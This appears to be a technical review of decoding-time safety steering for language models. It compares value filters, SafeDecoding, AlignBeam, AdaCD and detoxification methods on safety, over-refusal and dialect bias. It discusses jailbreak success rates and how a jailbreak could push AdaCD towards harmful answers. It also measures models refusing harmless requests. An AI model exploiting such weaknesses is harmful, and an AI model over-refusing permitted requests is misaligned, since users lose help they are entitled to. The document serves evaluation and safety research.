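Each method ran at five strengths, with 500 prompts per setting. At a given level of safety, the filter's responses were much closer to the base model's than the other methods' responses were. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable to or better than the baselines' on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, the filter's advantage came from safe outputs, on which the other methods lost helpfulness and some safety. All methods performed about equally well on unsafe outputs.

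A separate set of results shows what the filter's settings mean in practice. On HH-RLHF, where 84% of the base model's responses were harmless, they were:

| Target rate of unnecessary intervention (α) | Responses left unchanged | Judged harmless | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
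| 0.85 | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

The standard errors are about 1 to 3 points for harmlessness and 3.5 points for helpfulness. At an α of 0.05, the filter left most responses unchanged, and responses overall were no safer. Reaching 93.5% required changing more than half of all responses. On BeaverTails, an α of 0.25 brought no clear gain either, with 85.5% of responses judged harmless compared with 86% for the base model.

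The similarity results probably overstate the filter's advantage. Einbinder and colleagues compared each steered response with one particular response from the base model. The filter keeps the first token drawn whenever that token passes, so its output can match that response word for word until the first rejection. Controlled Decoding draws 40 tokens and then samples among them, so it would usually write something different even with λ at zero. Two ordinary responses from the base model would also differ. Part of the filter's lead may therefore come from reusing the same random draws, which makes no difference to a user who sees only one response.

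The safety ratings also need caution because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the base models, both supplied the labels for training and calibration and judged the results. The researchers refined its instructions by inspecting examples, and agreed with it on 256 of 280 responses (91%). Under those instructions, any slur is unsafe, even in a response that condemns it. The estimator could have learned such quirks, and the methods could then have scored well for avoiding them. This doesn't obviously favour the filter over the tilt, since both used the same estimates, but it could exaggerate how much every method improved safety.

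Llama also rated helpfulness, under instructions that counted complying with a harmful request as helpful and offering a safe alternative as unhelpful. Some of the fall from 50% to 42% in the table may therefore reflect refusals that a developer would want. There is some independent support for the filter from a separate reward model for general response quality, which gave the filter's responses the highest rewards at a given similarity to the base model.

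Changing one token can make a response safe or unsafe. When asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, the base model wrote that tampering with them is illegal without "permission" and then gave instructions. The filter replaced that word with "authorization", and the response became a warning. When asked how to make a petrol bomb, the base model refused, but the filter changed a word partway through the refusal and the response went on to describe one. An intervention based on exact values could not make responses less safe on average, but with learned values, an unnecessary intervention can turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

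### The noise test

To test the effect of errors directly, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the value estimates at every step. A noise level of 1 means that the noise varied as much as the estimates themselves normally do over a response. The figures are the shares of responses judged harmless:

| | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, filter | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.945 |
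| HH-RLHF, tilt | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 0.935 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.875 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, tilt | 0.795 | 0.830 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails, filter | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| BeaverTails, tilt | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.870 |

The filter produced more harmless responses than the tilt in 14 of the 15 comparisons, which Einbinder and colleagues take as evidence of its robustness. But the filter was already ahead without noise, so its lead doesn't show that it is less sensitive to errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter fell from 0.935 without noise to 0.875 at the highest noise level, while the tilt was at 0.795 in both cases. On BeaverTails, the filter lost 0.030 and the tilt 0.015. The filter held up better only on HH-RLHF. With standard errors of about 0.02 to 0.03, most of these changes could be due to chance.

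The tilt also ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths in the main experiments. At that setting, a token certain to end safely gains only 22% relative to one certain to end badly, since e^0.2 is 1.22. Because the tilt makes so little use of the estimates, noise in them can do little harm. The limit of tanh(λη/2) is also small, at only 0.01 for an error of 0.1. Einbinder and colleagues warn that the exponential amplifies errors, but that danger arises at high values of λ, which this test didn't include.

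They chose the settings so that both methods would meet a similar minimum value, though for the filter on PKU-SafeRLHF this meant an α of 0.85, which they advise against elsewhere. The figures without noise show that the two methods still did not start out equal. A more informative test would first adjust both methods until they were equally safe, and then add the noise.

### A tilt can also be selective

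Unlike the tilt, the filter removes every candidate token that scores below c and leaves the distribution unchanged when there are none. The experiments don't show which of these differences helps, because a tilt can be selective too.

Einbinder and colleagues derive such a tilt in an appendix. At each step, λ is the lowest strength that raises the next token's average value to at least c. If the average already reaches c, λ is zero and the base model's probabilities stay the same. After "People like you", the average is 0.67, so with c at 0.5 the tilt would change nothing. After "should", the average is 0.40, and a λ of about 0.72 would raise it to 0.5 by lowering the probability of "go" from 0.60 to 0.47. With the same cut-off, the filter would have excluded "should" at the previous step.

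Controlled Decoding used a fixed λ in the experiments, so it changed the probabilities at every step. Its losses on safe responses are evidence against constant steering, but not necessarily against graded penalties. The comparison also left out FUDGE's rule of multiplying the probabilities by V, which penalises very low values much more heavily than e^(λV) with a small λ.

### When every candidate fails

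If all 40 sampled tokens fall below the filter's cut-off c, the decoder still uses the one with the highest estimated value. This is most likely when the base model strongly favours an unsafe continuation. If acceptable tokens have a combined probability of 5%, 40 draws miss all of them 13% of the time, rising to 67% if their combined probability is only 1%.

This fallback's rate was about 70% at the strictest setting on HH-RLHF and below 10% in all other cases. Varying the number of candidates from 10 to 80 had no clear effect on safety or helpfulness on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, so the fallback may do little harm at moderate settings. But because of the fallback, even perfect estimates would not guarantee a safe response.

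A released version of the value estimator showed more modest benefits. HenDav's model card, *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, reports a test on 2,178 new HH-RLHF prompts with 8 candidates per token. The filter lowered the share of unsafe responses from 46.2% to 35.9%, but the average score from a separate helpfulness model also fell, from 0.532 to 0.466. The unsteered model's unsafe response rate is far above the 16% in the earlier HH-RLHF results, probably because the prompts or judging instructions differed.

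These results use the cut-off that HenDav recommends in place of the calibrated one. The released estimator predicts the probability of an unsafe ending, and the recommended setting rejects tokens above about 0.3, equivalent to a c of 0.7. This setting improved safety but lacks the guarantee that conformal calibration provides. Calibration gave a limit of about 0.8, equivalent to a c of 0.2. At that limit the method barely intervened, and the rate of unsafe responses stayed close to the base model's.

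According to the model card, an estimator that classifies text well can still fail to steer generation. The base model's internal representations differ slightly between reading a complete text in one pass and writing it token by token. HenDav therefore trained the released estimator on representations recorded during generation.

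## How much helpfulness is lost, and who bears the loss?

A penalty can make a model less useful in several ways, and a single helpfulness score doesn't show which of them occurred. Four kinds of loss need separate measures:

| Loss | What the user notices | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Broken, repetitive or unnatural sentences | Human ratings and, roughly, the perplexity of the output |
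| Accuracy | Wrong answers to ordinary questions | Tests with known answers, such as the school mathematics questions in GSM8K |
| Over-refusal | A refusal of a harmless request | The refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous |
| Suppression of legitimate speech | Worse responses to a dialect, or avoidance of a group's name | Any of these measures, calculated separately for each group |

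An unnecessary intervention does not necessarily reduce helpfulness, because the altered response may be just as good. Token bans on 8,000 overused patterns mainly made the text less fluent. A stronger LARA penalty lowered helpfulness ratings, but those ratings could not distinguish refusals from poor answers.

Perplexity does not detect most of these losses. A stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is easy to predict, so a model that refused everything would have a very low perplexity. A wrong digit in a mathematical answer may change only one token among hundreds. A large loss in a small part of the text can also have little effect on the average. If 2% of the tokens in a test come from a minority dialect, and steering quadruples the perplexity on those tokens and raises it by 5% elsewhere, the perplexity of the whole test rises by only about 8%.

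### SafeDecoding and the first two tokens

Some decoding methods raise the scores of tokens that begin a refusal, which makes over-refusal an obvious risk. An early example comes from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*. They noticed that when a jailbreak made "Sure" the most likely first token, tokens such as "Sorry" were still among the candidates. To promote these, they trained an expert, a copy of the base model fine-tuned on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. The decoder then works as follows:

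1. It takes the most likely tokens from the base model and the expert, and extends both lists until they have at least five tokens in common.
2. It gives each shared token the score P + a(P_plus − P), where P is the base model's probability, P_plus is the expert's and a is 3. It then rescales the scores so that they sum to 1.
3. After two tokens, the base model continues alone.

When a is 3, the score equals 3P_plus − 2P, which exaggerates the difference between the models. Suppose a harmless question sounds dangerous. The base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.55 and 0.40. The scores are −0.15 for "Sure" and 1.10 for "Sorry", so the response starts with an apology even though both models gave "Sure" the higher probability.

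On Vicuna-7B, an open model with little safety training, SafeDecoding lowered the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak from 40–100% to 0–9%. Ordinary helpfulness seemed almost unaffected. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama-2-7B-chat. However, MT-Bench covers subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, so it is a poor test of over-refusal.

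When only the opening is steered, the base model can also comply after refusing. In 31 of 250 responses, the model refused a harmful request and then complied. Xu, Jiang and colleagues calculated the success rates by searching for stock refusal phrases, a method that counts such responses as refusals.

A later test found larger losses. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeDecoding with its own method, NGSD. Before answering, NGSD has the base model rate the prompt's risk, and it uses a strength of 0.9 for risky prompts and 0.1 for others. It corrects a token only when enough disagreement has built up between the base model and a small safety expert. The table includes two tests of over-refusal. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, so a model can err by refusing or by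 answering. FalseReject contains only harmless requests that look harmful, and a higher score is better.

| Base model | Steering | GSM8K accuracy | XSTest errors | FalseReject score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 21.5% | 14.0% | 79.2% |
| | SafeDecoding | 10.5% | 25.0% | 49.9% |
| | NGSD | 17.8% | 18.2% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 81.5% | 15.6% | 22.0% |
| | SafeDecoding | 68.7% | 14.9% | 29.7% |
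| | NGSD | 78.8% | 21.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 93.2% | 13.6% | 60.0% |
| | SafeDecoding | 82.3% | 22.0% | 49.9% |
| | NGSD | 93.3% | 15.8% | 45.1% |

SafeDecoding lowered mathematical accuracy by 11 to 13 points on all three models. Shen and colleagues blame its fixed strength and its uniform correction of every token, and they found no single strength that gave both high safety and high usefulness. But they were testing a competitor to their own method. They also describe SafeDecoding as correcting every step, whereas Xu, Jiang and colleagues corrected only two steps, so part of the loss may come from a more intrusive version of the method.

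NGSD preserved most of the mathematical accuracy but increased over-refusal. Its FalseReject score was below the unsteered model's in all three cases and below SafeDecoding's in two. This is probably because mathematics questions don't look risky, so NGSD mostly leaves them alone, while harmless requests that sound dangerous are much more likely to trigger the stronger setting. A developer who tested NGSD only on mathematics would miss the over-refusal, which is its main drawback.

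### AlignBeam and a forced refusal

SafeDecoding needs an expert with the same vocabulary as the base model. AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) removes this requirement, so a small safety-trained model can steer a specialist model from another family. At each step, the decoder converts the safer model's 50 most likely tokens into text and looks for the same text in the base model's vocabulary. It drops any token that the base model would split into several pieces, which is about 12% of them when the vocabularies differ. It then averages the two models' probabilities for the remaining tokens and renormalises.

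This average is the same as SafeDecoding's formula with a set to 0.5, so it doesn't exaggerate the difference between the models. But while AlignBeam is active, it also excludes tokens outside the safer model's top 50. By default, it steers the first six tokens of three candidate responses. The base model completes all three, and a small judge model picks the safest.

Chawla and colleagues compared AlignBeam with a forced opening on Llama-3.1-8B, a model without safety training. The forced opening makes the model continue from "I cannot comply with that request because". They also tested Llama Guard, a separate classifier, as a filter on prompts. HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests, while JBB-Benign and OR-Bench-Hard contain harmless ones. The figures are the percentages of responses that contained a listed refusal phrase:

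| | HarmBench | AdvBench | JBB-Benign | OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.0 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Forced opening | 82.0 | 97.7 | 29.0 | 23.7 |
| AlignBeam | 79.6 | 94.4 | 26.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 98.2 | 99.4 | 38.0 | 34.5 |

AlignBeam refused slightly fewer requests than the forced opening, both harmless and harmful. The gap on harmless requests was three of 100 responses on JBB-Benign and about 12 of 855 on OR-Bench-Hard, and both differences could be due to chance. AlignBeam also chose among three candidates, while the forced opening produced one response. In a separate test on XSTest, removing the judge from AlignBeam raised its refusal rate by 6.4 points, so part of its advantage on harmless requests may come from the judge.

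The comparison probably understates the harm done by the forced opening. The list of refusal phrases includes "I cannot", so counting the opening would have given a refusal rate of 100%. The figures therefore presumably cover only the text after it. A user who saw the whole response would read "I cannot" every time, even if an answer followed.

A forced opening is also only one kind of hard intervention, and it is unusually blunt because it puts the same words in every response. Llama Guard's filter is another kind. It blocked more harmful requests but also led to more refusals of harmless ones. Neither result applies to phrase bans, grammars or cut-offs on a token's value.

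Phrase counting can overcount or undercount refusals. The list includes "illegal" and "harmful", so a useful answer that warns about the law can count as a refusal. Other refusals use words that are not on the list. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the safer model, phrase counting detected refusals in only 7.1% of AdvBench responses, although a separate classifier judged 99.6% harmless. A low over-refusal figure from this method may therefore reflect how the refusals were worded.

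Over-refusal depends more on which safer model is used than on how much weight it gets. In a separate run, Chawla and colleagues raised the safer model's weight from 0.10 to 0.50. Refusals of harmful AdvBench requests rose from 41.2% to 94.4%, but refusals of harmless OR-Bench-Hard requests rose only from 17.8% to 20.2%. In another test, they steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with safer models of two sizes. The steered model refused 62.8% of OR-Bench-Hard requests with the 0.5-billion-parameter safer model, compared with 41.1% with the 7-billion-parameter one. It also refused fewer of the harmful requests on HarmBench with the smaller safer model, at 70.7% compared with 94.6%. A poorly calibrated safer model can therefore give worse results on both harmless and harmful requests, and adjusting its weight will not fix this.

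With AlignBeam, accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 0.4 points, from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K and from 13.1% to 12.7% on a medical test. But Chawla and colleagues measured this with a single candidate, no judge and a more permissive instruction to the safer model, so the results don't show how much accuracy would be lost at the settings that produced the safety gains. The medical score was also so low to begin with that it had little room to fall.

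### Adding or subtracting the preference for refusal

SafeDecoding and AlignBeam apply the same kind of correction to harmless and harmful requests. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead presents adaptive contrastive decoding (AdaCD), which is designed to determine at each step whether the model needs a push towards refusal or away from it.

For example, Qwen3-8B refused to answer "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game. Its first token was "I", which had a probability of 61%. "Kill" and "Sure", which could have begun a helpful answer, had probabilities of only 0.9% and 0.4%.

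AdaCD runs the base model twice, once normally and once with the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!". Subtracting the normal logits from the prompted ones and applying the softmax gives a distribution, R, that is highest for the tokens the instruction promotes most. The new score for each token is

P_refuse + 4.5R or P_refuse − 4.5R

where P_refuse is its probability with the instruction. The decoder adds R only if two conditions hold:

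- The most likely token with the instruction is also the most likely token without it. (The formal rule requires 1 divided by the token's rank to be at least 0.9, which only the top rank satisfies.)
- The highest probability without the instruction is at least 0.9 times the highest probability with it.

Otherwise, the decoder subtracts R, so it encourages a refusal only when the model would have refused almost as confidently without the instruction. If the instruction raises the probability of "I" to 0.95 in the video game example, the normal probability of 0.61 is below the required 0.855, and the decoder subtracts R. In the actual test, subtraction raised "Kill" to 90% and "Sure" to 10%, so the model could begin a helpful answer.

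Qi and colleagues tested AdaCD on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, with three sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones. A classifier, WildGuard, decided whether each response was a refusal, which avoids the problems of a phrase list. Averaged over the models and datasets, the refusal rates were:

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.5% | 99.5% |
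| Always adding R | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtracting R | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.6% |

When R was always added, the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Safety hardly improved, because they already refused almost every harmful request. AdaCD lowered over-refusal by an average of 10.35 points (16 for Llama, 8 for Gemma and 7 for Qwen). GPT-4's ratings of answers to general questions barely changed, from 4.43 to 4.49 out of 5.

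Safety stayed about the same. Qi and colleagues report that AdaCD raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 0.13 points, but the averages in their results give a rise of about 0.07. The rise also depends on giving each dataset equal weight. On AdvBench, the largest of the three, refusals fell from 98.85% to 97.31% for Llama and from 99.81% to 99.04% for Qwen. If every request counts equally, AdaCD refused about eight fewer of the 2,460 harmful requests than the unsteered models did.

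These harmful requests were mostly direct, and the models recognised nearly all of them without help. A successful jailbreak would be harder for AdaCD to handle, because the jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely token without the refusal instruction. If the instruction still favours "Sorry", the first condition fails and the decoder subtracts the preference for refusal, which could make a harmful answer more likely. AdaCD therefore seems best suited to models that are too cautious, and its results don't show that it can make an unsafe model safe.

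### Detoxification and minority dialects

A small average loss can still fall heavily on one group. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested this with GPT-2 Medium, comparing four ways of reducing toxicity: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that generated 10 continuations and kept the least toxic.

The researchers first measured the steered models' perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, on each of three sets of non-toxic tweets that people had written. One set used what the study calls White-Aligned English, and another expressed the same content in African American English. The third contained words for minority groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim". The perplexity of a model's own output would not reveal the same loss, since a model that avoids one dialect can still write fluently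 in another.

PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the non-toxic White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority groups. Some of the increase for all groups probably came from the training data, which consisted of online comments instead of tweets, but that would not explain why the increase was so uneven.

A stronger penalty widened the gap between the dialects. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. When Xu, Pathak and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. This kind of growth is likely with exponential tilts because doubling the strength squares the factor that multiplies each token's probability, so a bias that looks tolerable at a low strength can become severe at a higher one.

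The researchers also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in African American English and 50 in White-Aligned English. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from unsteered GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but text quality was consistently lower for the African American English prompts. The difference was largest for staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi half as often for African American English prompts as for White-Aligned ones.

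Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to misleading associations in the toxicity data:

- Raters who don't know African American English often mistake harmless uses of it for toxicity.
- Many toxic comments attack minority groups, so the names of those groups appear often in comments with a toxic label. A model can then learn to treat the names themselves as signs of toxicity.

Changing a graded penalty into a cut-off would not remove these associations. All four methods had this problem, even though they applied what they had learned in very different ways, including a filter that discarded whole responses. A handwritten blocklist can also suppress a group's speech, for instance by banning a slur that its members use among themselves. But people can inspect a list and delete an entry, whereas an association inside a classifier is much harder to find.

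Speakers of African American English may have to change how they write to get a useful response. A model that avoids a group's name also makes that group harder to discuss. Xu, Pathak and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Evidence from recent models

The 2021 experiment used a small model from 2019, and a search found no comparable test of decoding penalties on recent models. Recent studies show that dialect bias persists without such penalties. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters favoured Standard American English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), which covers Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, rewriting questions in African American English lowered accuracy by 3.09 points. Random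 spelling noise and translation lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points, so unfamiliar wording alone doesn't seem to explain the loss.

The models that supply the scores for learned penalties may also be biased. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which reward models were 4% less accurate, on average, on texts in African American English, and often rated such texts lower. Methods such as ARGS use a reward model to choose tokens, so they could reproduce this bias at every step. The size of this effect is unknown.

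Some evidence also suggests that safety measures need not make dialect differences worse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the standard Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version, using questions in African American English. Without the safeguards, accuracy was only 1% lower, but the explanations scored 11% higher on a standard readability measure, meaning their language was simpler. The researchers interpret the simpler language as a stronger response to the user's dialect. However, those safeguards were trained into the model's weights, so the result may not carry over to a penalty that acts on individual tokens.

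## Do learned penalties hold up on text they were not trained for?

A learned score reflects patterns in its training texts, so it is less reliable for text that lacks those patterns. The expert and anti-expert in DExperts, for example, learned from English online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They can penalise a new insult that resembles the toxic comments, but their training data provides much less evidence for judging polite hostility, text in Swahili, or content that a reader objects to but most raters accepted. The resulting errors are systematic, unlike random noise in value estimates, so they recur on the same kinds of text.

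### Unfamiliar topics

On a new topic, a score can still detect harmful wording that means much the same everywhere, such as a threat. It cannot reliably detect harms that its training data did not cover, such as dangerous medical advice, and it might penalise a patient's plain description of symptoms for naming body parts.

A change of topic can also make a penalty too weak or too strong, even if every score is correct. Suppose a developer calibrates LARA on a set of prompts, half ordinary and half risky. The average cost is −1 on the ordinary prompts and 1 on the risky ones, so the overall average meets a limit of 0. If 80% of users' prompts are risky, the average cost rises to 0.6. Chittepu and colleagues set λ high as a precaution against this, which they describe as a practical heuristic that they have not analysed theoretically.

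### Implicit abuse

Implicit abuse conveys hostility without slurs, swearwords or open threats, for instance by claiming that a group is poor because its members don't value education. A scoring model that takes context into account could learn to recognise such claims, but only if its training data contains enough of them.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested DExperts on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written implicit hate speech about minority groups. They steered the smallest GPT-2 with the original expert and anti-expert at a strength of 1.5, generated one continuation per prompt, and counted it as safe if Perspective API scored it below 0.5:

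| | Prompts | Maximum length | Safe continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | RealToxicityPrompts | 20 tokens | 95.8% |
| DExperts | RealToxicityPrompts | 20 tokens | 100% |
| DExperts | ToxiGen | 30 tokens | 98.5% |

Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate, but these results don't support that. They do not report how many continuations they scored, and the drop could be due to chance if the number was small. With 200 continuations in each test, 98.5% would mean three failures. If the true failure rates were equal, all three would fall in the same test about 25% of the time. With 400 in each test, there would be six failures, and the chance of all six falling in the same test would be about 3%.

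Even a real drop might not reflect a weakness in DExperts. Surana and colleagues did not run unsteered GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts. If 10% of its continuations had been toxic, DExperts would have cut the share of toxic continuations by 85%. The ToxiGen continuations could also be 50% longer, which gave toxic text more room to appear.

The 98.5% figure is equally weak evidence of safety. Surana and colleagues scored outputs only with Perspective API, which they acknowledge may struggle to detect implicit hate. If it caught only one in ten hateful continuations, the true failure rate would be about 15%. They plausibly attribute the failures to training the anti-expert mostly on explicit abuse. They suggest training one on ToxiGen but did not try it.

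*CausalDetox* (2026) tested steering against implicit hate on newer models. It adjusts attention heads, which are parts of the network that move information between tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about penalties on token scores. With LLaMA-3-8B and 72 adjusted heads, doubling the strength had these effects:

| | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate dataset | 0.145 → 0.099 | 17 → 78 | 1.22 → 0.31 |
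| ToxiGen | 0.176 → 0.103 | 15 → 21 | 1.14 → 0.94 |

Stronger steering reduced implicit toxicity here, though not always, and it badly damaged the text on the first dataset. With Vicuna-7B and 18 heads, doubling the strength instead raised toxicity on the Implicit Hate dataset from 0.155 to 0.175.

Results on any fixed set of test prompts also do not establish resistance to an adversary who adapts to the penalty.

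### When detectors and people disagree

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found early on, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, that a toxicity detector becomes less informative as steering succeeds. Using a 1.4-billion-parameter model at DeepMind, they tried removing toxic documents from the training data, steering the model with PPLM, and filtering its output by generating up to four continuations and preferring those with low toxicity scores. On non-toxic prompts, the output filter alone lowered the toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.05. Combining it with the strictest filtering of the training data lowered it to 0.01.

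At least three people then judged each of 300 continuations per setting. Average human ratings fell along with the detector's scores, so the methods reduced toxicity. But the raters judged many of the continuations that the detector scored above 0.75 to be false alarms, and after strong detoxification, most were. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

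This pattern can appear even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, about 90% of the flagged outputs are toxic. If steering reduces the toxic share to 0.2%, only about 14% of the flagged outputs are toxic. Lowering the detector's score further would then mostly suppress harmless text.

The test format also introduces errors. Welbl and colleagues point out that 20 tokens may be too little context to judge, and that stopping there can cut a word short and leave "ass" at the end. They also found that the detector's scores could differ between groups when human ratings showed no clear difference. When they used tweets to prompt the model trained with the strictest filter, its toxicity probability was 0.22 for African American English and 0.14 for White-Aligned English. The average human toxicity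 ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Circular evaluation

A study cannot detect the unwanted outputs a scorer misses if its test misses them too. Suppose that 100 responses include 12 openly abusive ones and 8 implicitly abusive ones, and that both the scorer and the test classifier detect only open abuse. Steering removes the 12 and leaves the other 88 in their original proportions. The measured rate of abuse falls from 12% to zero, while the true rate falls from 20% to 9%. The share of implicit abuse rises slightly, from 8% to 9%, because some of the removed probability moves to it. The same thing happens when a model produces substitutes for banned strings.

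Separate classifiers can make the same errors. The comments used to train DExperts came from a dataset by Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective API. If Jigsaw's raters overlooked certain kinds of hostility, DExperts and Perspective API could both have learned to overlook them. Welbl and colleagues trained a separate classifier for their output filter so that they would not use Perspective API for both filtering and testing. But that classifier also learned from online comments that people had rated for toxicity, so its errors may be similar.

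Recent studies have tried to reduce this problem by adding other judges. Einbinder and colleagues, whose Llama judge also labeled the training data, added hand checks and a separate reward model. That model measures general quality, so it cannot reveal harms that Llama missed. Chittepu and colleagues used two kinds of judge, which gave conflicting results on LARA's penalty strength. Both ranked Safe RLHF best overall and rated ARGS and PARGS unhelpful, so those findings probably don't depend on the choice of judge. Human ratings of a random sample that includes responses the detector labeled safe would be more informative than a third automated judge, which might not settle the disagreement.

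### Other languages

DExperts could fail in another language without any visible sign. If its expert and anti-expert learned to tell toxic text from acceptable text only in English, they may make nearly the same predictions in Swahili, and the penalty would almost disappear. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that a lack of high-quality multilingual experts limits this approach. A common alternative is to translate a response into English, detoxify it and translate it back, but this can change its meaning and remove culturally important nuances.

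Methods that read the base model's internal representations, such as SASA, could transfer better if the model represents harm similarly in every language. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found shared structure in how a model processed English and Chinese prompts. But the model had learned mainly from English, Chinese and code, so this reveals little about languages with less training data.
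- *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in such languages are only weakly connected to the representations a model uses for safety in English. This evidence is correlational.
- *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues, as its title states, that the problem lies in how models act. Three models refused 80% to 94% of harmful prompts in Arabic, but 23%, 86% and 39% in Swahili.

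The last two findings may be compatible. A model could represent harm in Swahili very differently from harm in English. A boundary learned from English comments would then miss harmful Swahili text, while one learned from Swahili comments might work.

The base model may also need more help in languages other than English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same 75 harmful requests in six languages, without steering. The model produced no unsafe responses in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the true rate in English were also 9.3%, the chance of no unsafe responses in 75 attempts would be less than 1 in 1,000. Rates for individual languages are much less certain. On 25 of the requests, the rate in Swahili was 24%, with an uncertainty range of 11.5% to 43.4%. Einbinder and colleagues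 used the same Llama model to label their training data, so anyone adapting their method to these languages would first have to check the model's judgements in them.

Training on more languages seems to help. Versions of *IndicGuard* (2026), a safety classifier for 11 languages, correctly classified 82% to 83% of users' prompts and 78% to 82% of responses. A penalty based on such a classifier would still often act on wrong judgements. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) built safety training data in 44 languages and tested models in up to 60. Training on diverse data also improved safety in languages missing from the training data. However, prompts adapted to local culture exposed failures that translated prompts did not, and models differed in whether they were safer in English or in other languages.

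*Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) found that detoxification transferred better between languages with similar scripts and to languages that made up more of the original training data. With one model, toxicity fell by 10.41% in Spanish, 9.31% in German and 2.34% in English. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that steering Gemma-3's sentiment with an English word list succeeded 62.3% of the time in Icelandic, and that a multilingual list worked better. Neither paper tested a token-level safety penalty, so the results show where such a penalty is likely to work less well, but not by how much.

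### Differing personal standards

People disagree about what counts as toxic, and a single score can only approximate their average view. In the study by Welbl and colleagues, agreement among raters was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The toxic and non-toxic training sets for DExperts both left out comments that only a minority of raters found toxic, so the models had no examples of how to treat them.

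*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, offers limited evidence that a penalty could adapt to individual users. It used people's ratings of earlier responses to infer which of six categories, such as insults or threats, each person disliked most. It then applied the DExperts rule to Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts for that category instead of a trained expert and anti-expert. At the highest strength, the toxicity scores of the model's answers were on average 12.65% closer to those of answers the users had accepted. By age group, the change ranged from 29.56% closer (ages 55–64) to 4.17% further away (ages 18–24), but some groups were very small.

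The evaluation is also circular, because Perspective API supplied the scores for both the user profiles and the final test. Trache did not compare the method with one that gives every user the same penalty, so the gain may not come from personalisation.

### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models need a different approach because they do not build a response by extending a prefix. In the most common kind, the response starts as a row of blank positions. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank, using all the text filled in so far. The decoder commits some of these predictions, fixing those tokens in place, and leaves the other positions blank for later steps.

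A decoder can still lower a token's logit at any position, but this changes how penalties work:

- A value function has to estimate how a text with gaps will turn out, instead of how a prefix will continue.
- Many decoders commit the most confident predictions first. Penalising a position's leading token can therefore delay that position instead of changing the word.
- When the decoder commits several tokens in one step, the model predicted each without knowing the others. Two tokens that are harmless separately could form an insult together.

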